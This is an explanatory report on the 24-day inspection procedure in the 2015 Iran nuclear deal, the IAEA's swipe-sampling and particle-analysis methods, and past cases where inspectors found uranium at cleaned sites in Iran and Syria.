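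Albright agreed with much of this. He thought the negotiators had corrected a real defect in the protocol, its lack of consequences for a refusal, but had failed on speed. As far as his institute could find out, 24 days was a compromise between Iran's demand for three months and a demand on the other side for a few days at most. Nobody seems to have based the number on how long it takes to clean a building. When other governments said it was too long, the United States answered that nothing shorter was achievable.

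So the comparison with the older rules, though correct, does not resolve the objection of critics who wanted a shorter limit. Robert Einhorn, who had served on the American negotiating team until 2013, told The New York Times that inspections without notice were clearly unattainable, but that a limit shorter than 24 days would have been desirable.

Heinonen made a stronger objection, that the longer timetable would weaken the deterrent effect of the protocol's snap inspections. A government that expects inspectors tomorrow will be more careful than one that expects them next month. Moniz had the stronger legal argument, because the 24-hour rule still applied. Before the deal, Iran could also expect to refuse inspectors for much longer than 24 days. The objection holds only if other governments come to treat a refusal as normal until day 24. Albright argued that they should react after 24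 hours by slowing nuclear cooperation with Iran and approvals of exports to it.

At the House hearing, Representative Ileana Ros-Lehtinen questioned whether Iran accepted the arrangement, saying that its foreign and defence ministers were both telling Iranians that inspectors would not get into military sites. Kerry replied that the ministers were "taking care of a domestic constituency", and that an actual refusal would put Iran in material breach. The committee's Republican chairman, Ed Royce, complained that the procedure would expire after 15 years and leave only the protocol, which he said had not deterred Iran before.

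### What the critics thought Iran could hide

Opponents of the deal used Heinonen's testimony to support broader claims than he made. He said it was clear that Iran could not erase "a facility of sizable scale" in three weeks without leaving traces. He was concerned about small sites that might still be critical to making a weapon, such as a workshop that makes the uranium parts of a bomb. Such a workshop handles nuclear material, so he was disputing the defenders' case where it was strongest. He added that some of Iran's concealment in 2003 had left no traces for environmental sampling to detect.

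The former inspector described to reporters how Iran might clean up a site, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former Nuclear Inspector*. Iran could assemble all the parts of a bomb in a building of 239 square yards, about 200 square metres. It could remove the equipment in a night or two, then spend the rest of the 24 days laying new floors, tiling the walls, painting the ceiling and removing the ventilation. "How long will it take for you to renovate your home?" he asked.

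These remarks come from a fact sheet by Omri Ceren of the Israel Project, a group campaigning against the deal. Ceren went further than Heinonen, claiming that Iran had "completely scrubbed" Kalaye Electric in 2003. Heinonen told The New York Times that the renovated parts of the building showed no trace of enrichment, but that inspectors had found uranium in the parts Iran had not renovated. Moniz concluded from this case that cleaning fails, while Heinonen concluded that it works wherever it is thorough.

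Ceren also argued that an imperfect cleanup could be enough, because inspectors might find signs of nuclear activity without being able to say what it was, and no government would give up the deal over a finding that vague. Inspectors can learn more from a uranium particle than this suggests, because its isotopes show whether the uranium was enriched. They would not show how many centrifuges had been in the room, though, and a government that wanted to keep the deal could cite that uncertainty as a reason to stay in it.

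Albright, who told the senators that he and his institute were neutral on the deal, gave the most specific account of what Iran could and could not hide. He thought it could probably move and disguise three kinds of work within 24 days: high-explosive tests related to a weapon, a small factory making centrifuges, and a small enrichment plant using advanced centrifuges. The enrichment plant would have tens of machines, or at most a few hundred, in a building designed for quick removal and fitted with a system to contain leaks. He thought Iran would find it difficult to hide large-scale uranium conversion, plants with thousands of centrifuges, a reactor or reprocessing plant, or explosive tests that used natural uranium as a stand-in for the real core.

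The small enrichment plant is the hardest item to judge, but its low output is a reason not to overstate its importance. Albright estimated that each IR-2m centrifuge could produce about four separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, so 300 of them would produce about 1,200. Making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes between 4,000 and 5,000 units, so the plant would need around four years. It would be much faster with better machines or with uranium that Iran had already partly enriched, but inspectors would be watching that uranium most closely.

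Albright made clear that he was extrapolating about how fast Iran could clean a site. In the earlier cases Iran had months, not 24 days, and needed them because it had not expected anyone to ask about the sites. He assumed that a government planning to cheat under the new rules would learn from its mistakes and prepare its buildings to be emptied quickly. The defenders were extrapolating too. Moniz had an example of what inspectors could find, but none from a site designed to be cleaned.

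### Where they agreed

Set side by side, the statements show much less disagreement than the headlines did.

| Kind of work | Defenders | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Large enrichment plant | Scientists: 24 days is short enough | Heinonen and Albright: very hard to hide |
| Explosive tests with uranium | Scientists: 24 days is short enough | Albright: difficult to hide |
| Small enrichment plant | Energy Department official: any centrifuge tested leaves contamination | Albright: Iran could probably hide it |
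| Making uranium bomb parts | Energy Department official: contamination very difficult to clean | Heinonen: Iran might clean up in time |
| Small centrifuge factory | Kerry: monitoring of centrifuge production prevents diversion | Albright: Iran could probably hide it |
| Explosive tests without uranium | Energy Department official: Iran might hide them at first | Albright: Iran could probably hide them |

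Critics and defenders said nearly the same thing on the first two rows and the last, as did people who had not taken a side. In *Assessing the Iran Nuclear Agreement*, Satloff, Ross and colleagues (2015), staff of the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, thought that 24 days would probably not be enough to scrub a site where Iran had used nuclear material, but might well be enough to hide weapons design work or the manufacture of a bomb's non-nuclear parts. They asked the administration to explain what it planned to do about that.

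The factual dispute was about small sites that had handled uranium, where the Energy Department official and Heinonen contradicted each other. Traces of nuclear material were irrelevant to the centrifuge factory and the explosive tests without uranium, and there the two sides disagreed about how much such work mattered. Einhorn thought that Iran could probably remove the evidence of "lesser activities", but that more significant covert activities would be harder to hide. This holds for Albright's lists taken as a whole. It is less reassuring for weapons research, which Iran could do early and in small rooms, and which would shorten the time it needed to build a weapon once it had the material.

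### How the public heard it

Opponents often reduced all this to the claim that Iran would get 24 days' notice of an inspection. In *Yes, Iran Can Hide Nuclear Weapons in 24 Days*, published on the conservative site The Daily Signal, Dodge (2015) wrote that Iran would have "24 days to prepare", but added that many things had to happen before the 24 days began. The New York Times also used the phrase "24-day notice" when summarizing the views of Senator Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Corker himself argued, more precisely, that the IAEA's first request for an explanation would already warn Iran.

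Calling the 24 days "notice" implied that every visit would involve that wait, when it was the longest the deal allowed Iran to refuse access. It also left out that Iran would have to argue its case before the Joint Commission during those weeks, with foreign intelligence agencies watching the site. Dodge's headline about hiding "nuclear weapons" went well beyond her text, which referred to hiding "elements" of a nuclear programme.

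The administration also simplified. By late July the Times had reported Moniz's insistence that Iran could not hide traces of "illicit nuclear work", a phrase that covers far more than work with nuclear material. In the NPR interview he also tried to defend his April promise of "anywhere, anytime access", saying he had meant a well-defined process that would settle the matter within a finite period. Few people would understand "anytime" that way, and the explanation can't have helped his credibility with people who had believed the promise.

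### The vote in Congress

Some Democrats shared the worry about clean-ups. Eliot Engel, the senior Democrat on the House committee, asked at the July hearing how anyone could be sure that Iran would not use the delays to sanitize sites. Senator Schumer, who had demanded unannounced inspections in January, came out against the deal in August. He accepted that inspectors would probably still detect radioactive material after 24 days, but he worried that Iran could use the delay to hide work on bomb parts that give off no radiation. Albright and the Washington Institute staff had made a similar point.

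Schumer was one of four Senate Democrats who voted with the Republicans on 10 September to end debate on a resolution of disapproval. The motion got 58 votes to 42, two short of the 60 needed. The next day the House rejected a resolution approving the deal, by 269 to 162, but this had no legal effect. Two more attempts in the Senate failed, and the review period ended on 17 September. No resolution had reached Obama for him to veto, and the deal went ahead with the 24-day procedure unchanged.

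## How laboratories find nuclear material after a clean-up

In 2015 Heinonen and the Energy Department official disagreed about small workshops that had handled uranium. Whether inspectors could still find uranium there after a clean-up depends on how much the work spreads around a room, how much a cleaning crew would miss, and how little a laboratory needs to detect it. Inspectors use environmental sampling, in which they wipe surfaces with clean cloths and laboratories search the cloths for particles too small to see.

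Swipe sampling began in Iraq in the 1990s. Inspectors could not collect their usual samples from a bombed nuclear facility, so they wiped the damaged equipment with cotton towels, according to an IAEA article on the method. The agency's *Keys to the Nuclear File* (2002) reports that analysts at its laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, used such samples to verify the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Most of the agency's other methods check that a state has reported its nuclear material correctly, while swipes help it check whether the state has left any out. That is close to the test that paragraph 78 of the Iran deal sets for a suspect site.

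### How uranium spreads

Uranium is hard to handle without making dust. The uranium hexafluoride that feeds an enrichment plant is a solid at room temperature and becomes a gas when heated. The pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mostly draws air in, but a little gas can escape when workers connect a cylinder or replace a machine. The gas reacts at once with moisture in the air and forms fine particles that drift and settle.

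Making and testing bomb parts leaves more contamination. Machining uranium metal produces chips and fine powder, which oxidize in air. An explosive test around a uranium core scatters part of the core.

Stephan Vogt, who headed the IAEA's Environmental Sample Laboratory, compared nuclear work to cooking, which always splatters something around the kitchen. "Afterwards you clean but you will never be able to clean 100 percent," he said, according to The Fiji Times. Many of the particles left behind are about a micrometre across, roughly a hundredth the width of a human hair. They cling to surfaces, and people carry them on shoes and clothing into rooms where nobody has worked with uranium.

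### Taking the swipes

The sampling cloth is a 10-centimetre square of specially clean cotton, according to the Taipei Times (2005), whose reporter visited the laboratory. David Donohue, who then ran its clean rooms, said the agency trained inspectors to look for dust, where particles gather. Soil makes a poorer sample because it contains too much organic material, he told reporters on a visit that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn also covered. Indoor access therefore matters a good deal, because an inspector who has to work outside a locked building, or in a neighbouring one, is looking in worse places.

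Rauf, who had worked on verification policy at the IAEA, describes how the agency handles swipe samples in *Environmental Sampling in Iran* (2016). Each kit holds six sterile swipes, and inspectors fill at least three or four bags at each location and seal them on the spot. At Seibersdorf, staff open the bags in a sterile room and replace the labels with numbers so that the analysts do not know which country a sample came from. The agency keeps one set and sends two or three others to laboratories chosen at random from a network of 18 in nine countries. Their results must match before the IAEA reports a finding, positive or negative.

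Dividing the samples among laboratories protects the accused state as well as the agency, because if one laboratory contaminates its samples or makes a mistake, the others' results should differ. Rauf adds that inspectors could leave one sealed bag at the IAEA's office in Iran, to be opened if anyone disputed the result.

### Averaging a swipe or measuring one particle

Laboratories usually screen a swipe first, without damaging it, by measuring the gamma rays and X-rays it gives off. This shows roughly how much uranium is there. They can then analyse the sample in two ways.

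In bulk analysis, technicians burn the cloth, dissolve the ash in acid, separate out the uranium and plutonium, and measure each. This gives the total amount and average composition of the uranium and plutonium on the cloth. In particle analysis, they lift the dust off the cloth, spread it on a small plate, search for the grains that contain uranium, and measure those one at a time.

The difference between bulk and particle analysis matters most when there is very little to find. Suppose a swipe has picked up 100 nanograms (billionths of a gram) of natural uranium, roughly the amount in 30 milligrams of ordinary soil dust, plus one micrometre-sized particle of weapons-grade uranium containing about 5 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of uranium. Bulk analysis would give a uranium-235 share of about 0.715% by weight, against 0.711% for natural uranium, and a cautious analyst might well call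 the sample natural. Particle analysis would show uranium enriched to 90% if it found that one particle.

Both methods use mass spectrometers, which sort atoms by weight. The machine gives the atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter atoms more, and detectors count the atoms on each path. To measure single particles, the IAEA uses secondary ion mass spectrometry, in which a beam of charged atoms sweeps across the plate and knocks material loose. The operator sees where uranium comes off, then returns to each spot to measure it.

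In the Reuters report *What could U.N. sleuths unearth at Iran's Parchin base?*, Dahl (2013) described the agency's new machine of this type, which had cost 3.8 million euros and filled its own room. The machine is large because it uses a larger magnet to separate uranium-235 atoms from molecules made of one lead atom and one aluminium atom, which can weigh almost exactly the same. Ordinary dust contains both metals, so without this separation the laboratory could mistake lead for enriched uranium.

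Some laboratories instead use a nuclear reactor to find the grains worth analysing. They press the dust against a thin film and expose it to neutrons, which split some of the uranium-235 atoms. The fragments leave tracks in the film, and the densest clusters of tracks point to particles that are large or highly enriched.

### What the isotopes show

Soil and rock contain about three parts per million of uranium, so finding it proves very little. Laboratories look for evidence in the proportions of its isotopes.

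| What the laboratory finds | What it means | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.7% uranium-235 | Natural uranium | Soil, rock, building dust |
| More than 0.7% | Enriched uranium | Reactor fuel, imported equipment |
| Less than 0.7% | Depleted uranium, the waste from enrichment | Armour-piercing ammunition, radiation shielding |
| Uranium-236 | Uranium that has spent time in a reactor | Recycled uranium bought abroad |
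| Plutonium | Material made in a reactor | Fallout from old atmospheric bomb tests |

Laboratories can learn more from a set of particles than from a single one. A plant that enriches uranium to 3.67% should leave grains at many enrichment levels up to that figure, along with grains of depleted uranium. A grain at 20% or 60% would show that somebody had enriched uranium further. Isotopes can also help identify where plutonium came from, since weapons-grade plutonium contains much less plutonium-240 than plutonium from fallout does.

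The hardest case is secret work with natural uranium, such as converting smuggled yellowcake or testing explosives around a natural-uranium core. The isotopes would look like those of uranium in soil. Particle analysis still helps, because a grain made almost entirely of uranium differs from ordinary dust, and its shape and chemistry can show that it came from an industrial process. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector in Iraq, presumably meant this when he told Dahl there would be a good chance of finding "man-modified uranium" after such tests.

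### How little is enough, and how long it takes

Rauf says the laboratories can detect about a nanogram of material. The IAEA says its machines can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium in a sample, which is less than a thousandth of Rauf's figure. About 200 micrometre-sized particles contain a nanogram of uranium. A single particle about 0.6 micrometres across contains a trillionth of a gram, so by the IAEA's figure one ordinary particle is enough for a measurement.

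Such a particle still contains some 13 billion uranium atoms. If the uranium is natural, about 90 million of them are uranium-235. A spectrometer that registered only one atom in a hundred would still count about 900,000 of these, which is plenty for a measurement. Measuring a particle is therefore easier than the two steps before it, in which the inspector picks it up on a cloth and the laboratory finds it among a great many grains of ordinary dust.

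After an inspection on day 24, laboratory results would usually take weeks and sometimes months, because the samples must be shipped, wait in a queue and be screened, and several laboratories must agree. Dahl reported that the new machine could handle 100 to 150 samples a year, or about one every three days, up from 30 to 40 a year before. The delay does not help a state that has left traces behind, because it cannot clean the samples once inspectors have sealed them in bags.

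### A worked example

One milligram of uranium, about the amount in a coarse sand-sized grain of uranium oxide, is equivalent to 200 million micrometre-sized particles of 5 picograms each. If a workshop released that much into a room and cleaners removed 99.99% of the particles, 20,000 would remain.

If the swipes recover one in every 1,000 of the remaining particles, inspectors can expect to collect about 20. Assuming the particles are scattered independently, the chance of collecting none is *e*⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. If the swipes recover only one in 100,000 after equally thorough cleaning, the expected number falls to 0.2, and the chance of collecting none rises to *e*⁻⁰·², or about 82%.

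The amount released matters just as much:

| Uranium released | Particles left after cleaning | Chance of a miss, recovering 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a miss, recovering 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microgram | 20 | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 milligram | 20,000 | 2 in a billion | 82% |
| 1 gram | 20 million | Practically nil | Practically nil |

The cleaning and recovery rates are invented, and real ones would vary from room to room, but the pattern does not depend on them much. In the table, a factor of a thousand separates near-certain failure from near-certain success for the inspectors, and the outcome is in doubt only in a narrow band in between.

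The figures for the sites that people argued about in 2015 support the deal's defenders. Heinonen's workshop would shape uranium metal for a bomb. If it handled 25 kg, enough for one weapon, it would have to lose no more than one part in 25 million to keep its release down to a milligram. Albright's small enrichment plant would take in at least five tonnes of natural uranium to produce the 25 kg, so losing even one part in a billion would release five milligrams.

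The estimates count only material that escapes into the room, however, and Albright assumed a plant designed to contain its leaks. A room in which engineers had run one or two centrifuges on uranium for a week might release very little, and would be much nearer the top of the table. Inspectors might want to find such a room precisely because it would be a long way from producing a bomb.

Real particles also collect in some places and not in others, so inspectors are more likely to miss them if they choose sampling spots badly and less likely if they go where the dust is. Rauf's requirement that the laboratories match makes a formal finding harder still. If inspectors collect only four particles on average, spread over four sets of swipes, there is a 98% chance that at least one set contains a particle but only about a 16% chance that all four do. Read strictly, the requirement would leave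 many such cases without a formal finding, even though one laboratory had detected something. With 20 particles on average, the chance that all four sets contain one rises to about 97%.

### What the head of the laboratory said

In the spring of 2013, when the IAEA was trying to get into Parchin, an Iranian military base, Vogt told Reuters of uranium particles, "You cannot get rid of them by cleaning." He said they also could not be diluted so far that his laboratory would miss them, and that finding them was "just a matter of time." He stressed that he was speaking generally and not about Iran.

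He also told Dahl that inspectors might find nothing on the first visit. People who quoted this in 2015 tended to leave out his further point that "the more often we go, the higher the probability" of picking up traces "in some corner, at some table, in some plumbing".

The arithmetic supports him on both points. In the bad case above, with 0.2 particles expected per visit, one visit would miss the material 82% of the time, but 15 equally poor visits would all miss it only about 5% of the time. The 24-day procedure was designed to get inspectors into a site once. It doesn't stop the IAEA from asking to return, but if Iran refused again, the agency would presumably have to start over with a new request.

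Heinonen, who later became the critics' main technical witness, agreed with much of this in 2013. He told Dahl that a clean-up would make the inspectors' work considerably harder, but that complete sanitization was "very difficult to achieve" if nuclear material had been there. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general and Heinonen's former superior, was less confident about Parchin. A month after Vogt spoke, Amano said that because of Iran's activities there it might "no longer be possible to find anything" even with access, according to AFP's *IAEA head slams Iran over stalled nuclear probe* (2013). Vogt's and Amano's statements are compatible, because Vogt was talking about places where someone had used uranium, and nobody outside Iran knew whether Parchin was one.

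Rauf made the most careful version of the claim, writing that no inspected state could "confidently" remove all signs of nuclear material from a place where it had used some. A state that cleans a room does not know how many particles it has left or where the inspectors will wipe. Even if its chance of escaping detection were 82%, it could not work that out beforehand, and it would be risking the whole deal.

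### The Energy Department's tests

Moniz cited more direct evidence from tests in 2015, in which he said specialists tried and failed to clean up very small quantities of uranium. The tests address the weakest part of the defenders' case, because small releases are the hardest for inspectors to find.

The department does not appear to have published the details, which makes the result difficult to apply to Iran. It would help to know how much uranium the specialists started with, its form, how long they had to clean, and how many swipes it took to find traces they had missed. It would also help to know whether the people taking the swipes had been told where the uranium was, which would have made their task much easier than an inspector's.

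Moniz's public testimony that July gave just as few figures. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Impacts of the Joint Comprehensive Plan* (2015), he said on 29 July that the United States had "very, very sensitive capabilities" for detecting nuclear material, that these had been proven in the past, and that he could say more in a classified setting. He had made a similar offer to the House the day before, so members of Congress may have seen stronger evidence than the public has. Outsiders can reasonably count the tests in favour of the deal's defenders, but they can't tell whether the results would apply to a workshop designed to be emptied.

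### Why half-life is the wrong argument

Obama's remark that nuclear material "leaves a trace" and that this was high school physics encouraged a common confusion about radioactivity. At the House hearing, Representative Brian Higgins said critics had compared the deadline to a police officer phoning a drug dealer to announce a raid in 24 days. He asked Moniz to respond by discussing the half-lives of uranium and plutonium. A half-life is the time in which half the atoms of a radioactive substance decay.

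Moniz replied that the half-life of the most common uranium isotope is roughly the age of the Earth. He then argued, rightly, from the sensitivity of detection instead. Kerry was less careful when another member pressed him on the 24 days. He said that Iran could not hide the remains of nuclear activity in "2,400 years", according to the transcript published by the House Committee on Foreign Affairs.

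Traces of uranium-238 and plutonium-239 would not decay noticeably in 24 days. About one uranium-238 atom in 100 billion decays in that time. Plutonium-239, with a half-life of some 24,000 years, decays faster, but the loss is still far too small to matter. This slow decay has no bearing on whether someone can wipe the traces away.

Uranium's long half-life makes it harder to detect by its radiation, because few of its atoms decay. In a micrometre-sized particle of natural uranium, about one atom decays every three months, so a Geiger counter would register nothing. Laboratories can find such a particle because mass spectrometers count the atoms themselves, without waiting for them to decay.

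### What a trace cannot settle

The case for sampling depends on inspectors being able to wipe the surfaces they choose. Under managed access, Iran could cover equipment, keep some rooms closed or have its own staff take the swipes. Rauf thought it acceptable for Iranian staff to take them if inspectors supplied the kits, watched and filmed every swipe, and sealed the bags themselves. He also thought Iran could have a sensible reason to ask for this, because inspectors' clothing can carry particles from a previous inspection in another country. This is rare but has happened. Closed rooms are a more serious problem because laboratories cannot test surfaces that nobody wiped.

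A real particle may also have an innocent source. Depleted uranium on an army base could come from ammunition. Second-hand equipment can carry enriched uranium from the country where it was first used, and Iran has offered that explanation for some of what inspectors found. To test that claim, the IAEA needs shipping records, interviews and samples from the supplier, some of which depend on other governments' cooperation.

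An isotope ratio also does not show when the uranium arrived. Uranium-234, a rare isotope, slowly decays into thorium-230, so the amount of thorium shows how long ago the uranium was last purified. A micrometre-sized particle of weapons-grade uranium gains about 360 thorium atoms a year, few enough to make dating very difficult, and a natural-uranium particle of that size gains about two. Even a perfect measurement would give only the date of purification, which could be years before anyone brought the material into the building.

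Whether enriched particles showed a breach of the 2015 deal could depend on when the work that left them was done. Particles from 2016 would be a breach, but particles from 2002 would confirm an old suspicion. If inspectors could not date the work from the swipes alone, Iran would say the traces were old, and the inspectors would have to find out from purchase records, satellite pictures and the people who had worked there.

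## Cleaned sites where inspectors still found uranium

Since 2003, IAEA inspectors have taken swipe samples at several places that a government had refitted, emptied or razed before letting them in. Laboratories still found uranium in samples from four sites in Iran and one in Syria. The agency's reports to its Board of Governors record when it asked for access, when it got in and how the government explained the result. One of these sites was the Kalaye Electric workshop, Moniz's main example in 2015. Three of the others became known only after the deal.

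### Kalaye Electric

From 1997 to 2002 Iran concentrated its centrifuge research at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran. In February 2003 Iranian officials told the IAEA that they had made centrifuge parts there but had never tested them with nuclear material. The agency asked to visit the workshop and take swipes. Iran refused, saying that only states with an Additional Protocol in force had to allow such visits, and it did not yet have one. The IAEA acknowledged in its June 2003 report, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, that Iran did not have to declare a workshop that only made centrifuge parts, so the agency could only appeal to Iran's promise of transparency.

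In March Iran let inspectors into part of the site but kept one building shut, claiming that it was a store and that nobody had the keys. In May it opened the whole workshop but refused to allow swipe samples, and it refused again in July. Inspectors took samples between 9 and 12 August, about 170 days after the first request. By then Iran had made "considerable modification" to the premises, and the IAEA warned in its August report that this might affect the accuracy of the sampling. Iranian officials said they were turning a storehouse into a laboratory.

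On 16 September the IAEA told Iran that the swipes had picked up particles of high- and low-enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. According to the IAEA's November report, Iran admitted on 21 October that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium hexafluoride. The gas came from a shipment Iran had imported in 1991 without telling the agency. In March inspectors had found that 1.9 kg of the shipment was missing, and Iran had blamed leaking valves.

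The missing gas was already hard to explain before inspectors took swipe samples at Kalaye. IAEA centrifuge experts had also concluded that Iran could not have built the machines they saw at Natanz without testing some with uranium. The particles therefore added to other evidence inspectors were gathering.

Kalaye is good evidence that a refit can fail to remove uranium, but some of the particles probably did not come from Iran's own tests. Iran said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2% and blamed the contamination on centrifuge parts bought abroad. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the IAEA accepts that some of the enriched particles found in Iran in earlier years came from imported components.

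A workshop built with new parts would have contained only the uranium that Iran's tests released. The 1.9 kg of gas held about 1.3 kg of uranium, so a leak of one part in a million would have left little more than a milligram in the building. Under the illustrative figures used earlier for a thorough cleaning, the chance of detecting a milligram ranges from about one in five to near certainty, depending on how well the swipes pick up particles.

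Iran had also moved the centrifuges long before the inspectors came. It dismantled the test equipment at the end of 2002, before the IAEA's first request. In early October 2003 officials said they had scrapped all the centrifuges from Kalaye, but at the end of that month they presented them. The swipes proved that Iran had lied about the building, but inspectors could not have used them to find the centrifuges.

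### Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a large building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the ruins quickly. The first commercial satellite pictures the IAEA could get, taken 48 days after the attack, already showed large-scale clearing and levelling. Governments that believed the building was an unfinished nuclear reactor did not share their information with the agency until April 2008.

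The IAEA asked Syria for a visit on 2 May 2008, and Syria agreed on 31 May. Inspectors took samples on 23 June, 52 days after the request and 291 days after the bombing. Syria opened every building at the site but provided no documents to support its claim that it was an ordinary military installation, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008).

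Laboratories found "a significant number" of natural uranium particles that had been chemically processed and were unlike anything found in soil. This was unexpected, because the governments that alleged the site was a reactor had said that Syria had not yet brought any nuclear material to it. Syria replied that the number was very small, and pointed out that one sample contained three particles while four others taken within 30 metres contained none. Its only explanation was that Israel's missiles had carried the uranium. Israel answered that it "could not have been the source", according to a later IAEA report.

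Particles settle unevenly, so the four empty samples do not weaken the finding. But inspectors who had wiped only those spots would have found nothing in that part of the site.

The IAEA could not tell from the uranium that the building had been a reactor, so it relied on the building's size and layout and on pumps powerful enough to cool a reactor of the alleged type. In 2011 it concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

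The agency had asked on 2 May 2008 to see three other Syrian sites that it thought might be connected with Dair Alzour. Shortly afterwards, satellite pictures showed landscaping at those sites and the removal of large containers. Critics of the Iran deal feared something similar, that a clean-up would begin when inspectors asked for access.

Syria did not allow sampling until 2024, about 16 years later. In September 2025 the IAEA reported many particles of processed natural uranium at one of the three sites, according to an AFP story carried by SpaceWar. The Assad government had fallen by then, and the new government had no information to explain the particles. It had let inspectors back in June to take more samples at the same site. The agency had not yet evaluated the results, according to Arab News' *UN watchdog finds uranium traces at suspected Syrian former nuclear site*.

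### Turquzabad

In September 2018 Israel publicly named a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Iran had held shipping containers there for years and had already begun to empty it. Satellite pictures from mid-July to mid-August 2018 show trucks at the site and items leaving it. Pictures from early November onward show Iran scraping and landscaping the ground.

The IAEA first asked Iran about the site in January 2019, and Iran replied that it held no undeclared material. Inspectors took samples there in late February, and Iran apparently did not refuse them access. By then, about five months had passed since the public accusation and more than three since the scraping began, but less than two since the IAEA's first question.

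The swipes, taken after the site had been emptied, picked up natural uranium particles that might have come from converting uranium into other chemical forms. Further analysis of the same samples found low-enriched particles containing uranium-236 and slightly depleted particles. The IAEA wrote to Iran about these particles in September 2020, a year and a half after the inspection, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022).

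The Associated Press (2020) noted that the result appeared to confirm what Israel and the United States had alleged. The IAEA concluded that the containers had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both. It believes Iran dismantled some of them on the spot and drove others away intact in 2018. Iran says it dismantled all of them and never stored anything nuclear there. By February 2025, Iran had not provided the information it had promised about where the dismantled containers went.

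Turquzabad supports the defenders' claim that inspectors can detect uranium at a cleaned site, but inspectors lost track of the containers. Finding traces where a truck once stood does not help much if the material has gone to another building. A 24-day limit would have been short enough to catch Iran scraping the soil, but Iran could have driven a container across Tehran in much less time.

### Varamin and Marivan

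The IAEA's questions about Varamin and Marivan concerned work Iran did around 2003. At Varamin, south-east of Tehran, Iran ran a small undeclared plant from 1999 to 2003. The IAEA assessed in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that the plant milled uranium ore, converted it to oxide and made uranium hexafluoride on a laboratory scale.

*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) summarizes what the IAEA learned about how Iran closed the Varamin plant. Iran recorded how contaminated each piece of equipment was, sorted the pieces into 13 containers by contamination level, and classed five of the containers as essential. It then demolished most of the buildings, scraped the ground and landscaped it. The IAEA thinks that containers from Varamin eventually ended up at Turquzabad, although the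 work at Varamin cannot explain the enriched and depleted uranium particles at Turquzabad.

Marivan, near the town of Abadeh, was an outdoor site for testing conventional explosives, with a group of support buildings nearby. The IAEA has information that Iran may have planned to use nuclear material there in 2003. In July 2019, immediately after the agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad, Iran began demolishing the support buildings. The agency did not ask about Marivan until August, so Iran presumably expected the question. Iranian officials later said a private buyer had knocked the buildings down to recover the metal.

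Iran did not answer the August questions about either site. On 26 and 27 January 2020 the IAEA demanded access to both, and Iran said it was "unable" to grant it. A day later Iran wrote that it would "not recognize any allegation on past activities", citing the 2015 deal and the Board of Governors' resolution of December 2015, which had closed an earlier inquiry into Iranian weapons work.

Iran did not offer the alternatives that the Additional Protocol requires when a state cannot open a site, according to the IAEA's *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020). The agency held talks with Iran in February, April and May, and sent it more of the evidence, including information that Iran had provided in 2003. On 2 June Iran wrote that its position on "such non-urgent issue" should not count as a denial of access.

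Later that month Iran set out its legal case in a note, complaining that the request rested on copies of papers that were "neither authentic nor even related to any open-source". It said intelligence services had fabricated the information. Critics had predicted this kind of argument about sources in 2015, and it helped Iran prolong the dispute. But it did not persuade the Board, which called on Iran on 19 June to give prompt access.

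Iran ended its refusal on 26 August, when it reached an agreement in Tehran with Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general. Inspectors sampled Varamin before the end of that month, about 215 days after the request. They sampled the second site, Marivan, in the last week of September (Associated Press, *UN atomic watchdog inspects disputed Iranian nuclear site*, 2020), about 245 days after the request.

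Laboratories found processed uranium at both sites. The particles at Varamin were consistent with the conversion work that the IAEA suspected, and they had survived demolition, scraping and 16 years in the open. Iran had said that the site made sodium sulphate until 2004, which would not explain the particles. It then suggested that a third party had contaminated both sites as sabotage, but offered no evidence. Varamin is the strongest example for the deal's defenders, because uranium remained even though Iran had dismantled the plant in an orderly way and kept records of what was contaminated. But traces were also easy to find there, because milling ore makes a lot of dust.

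The evidence from Marivan is much less clear. The particles there were depleted uranium, and in 2023 Iran gave an explanation for them that the IAEA accepted as possible. The agency then stopped treating the site as an outstanding issue, but kept its view that Iran had carried out undeclared work there. According to Albright and colleagues, inspectors could not enter the control bunker during their visit, and Iran later demolished it. Iran told the agency that looters had stripped the bunkers first. Finding uranium at the site therefore did not establish what Iran had done with it, and inspectors can no longer search the bunker for evidence that might have helped.

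The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005, after the disclosures that included Kalaye. It did not make such a finding over the later cases until June 2025, more than six years after inspectors sampled Turquzabad. The agency's overall assessment that spring contained clear evidence of past violations but none of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Iran rejected the assessment and said in a reply circulated by the IAEA that it honours its commitments under the agreement. Critics had worried that Iran would face no penalty if inspectors found a site clean, but even at these sites, where inspectors found uranium, the penalty took years.

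### Why none of these cases tested the 24 days

The IAEA did not use the deal's access procedure, Section Q, at any of the five sites. The Kalaye case came 12 years before the deal, and Syria was never part of it. At Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, the agency relied on the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. In January 2020 it told Iran that its requests at Varamin and Marivan were "not related to" its monitoring of the nuclear deal. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report Notes Progress on Investigation* also describes them as requests under the protocol. There appears to be no public record that the IAEA invoked Section Q anywhere else before Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal in February 2021.

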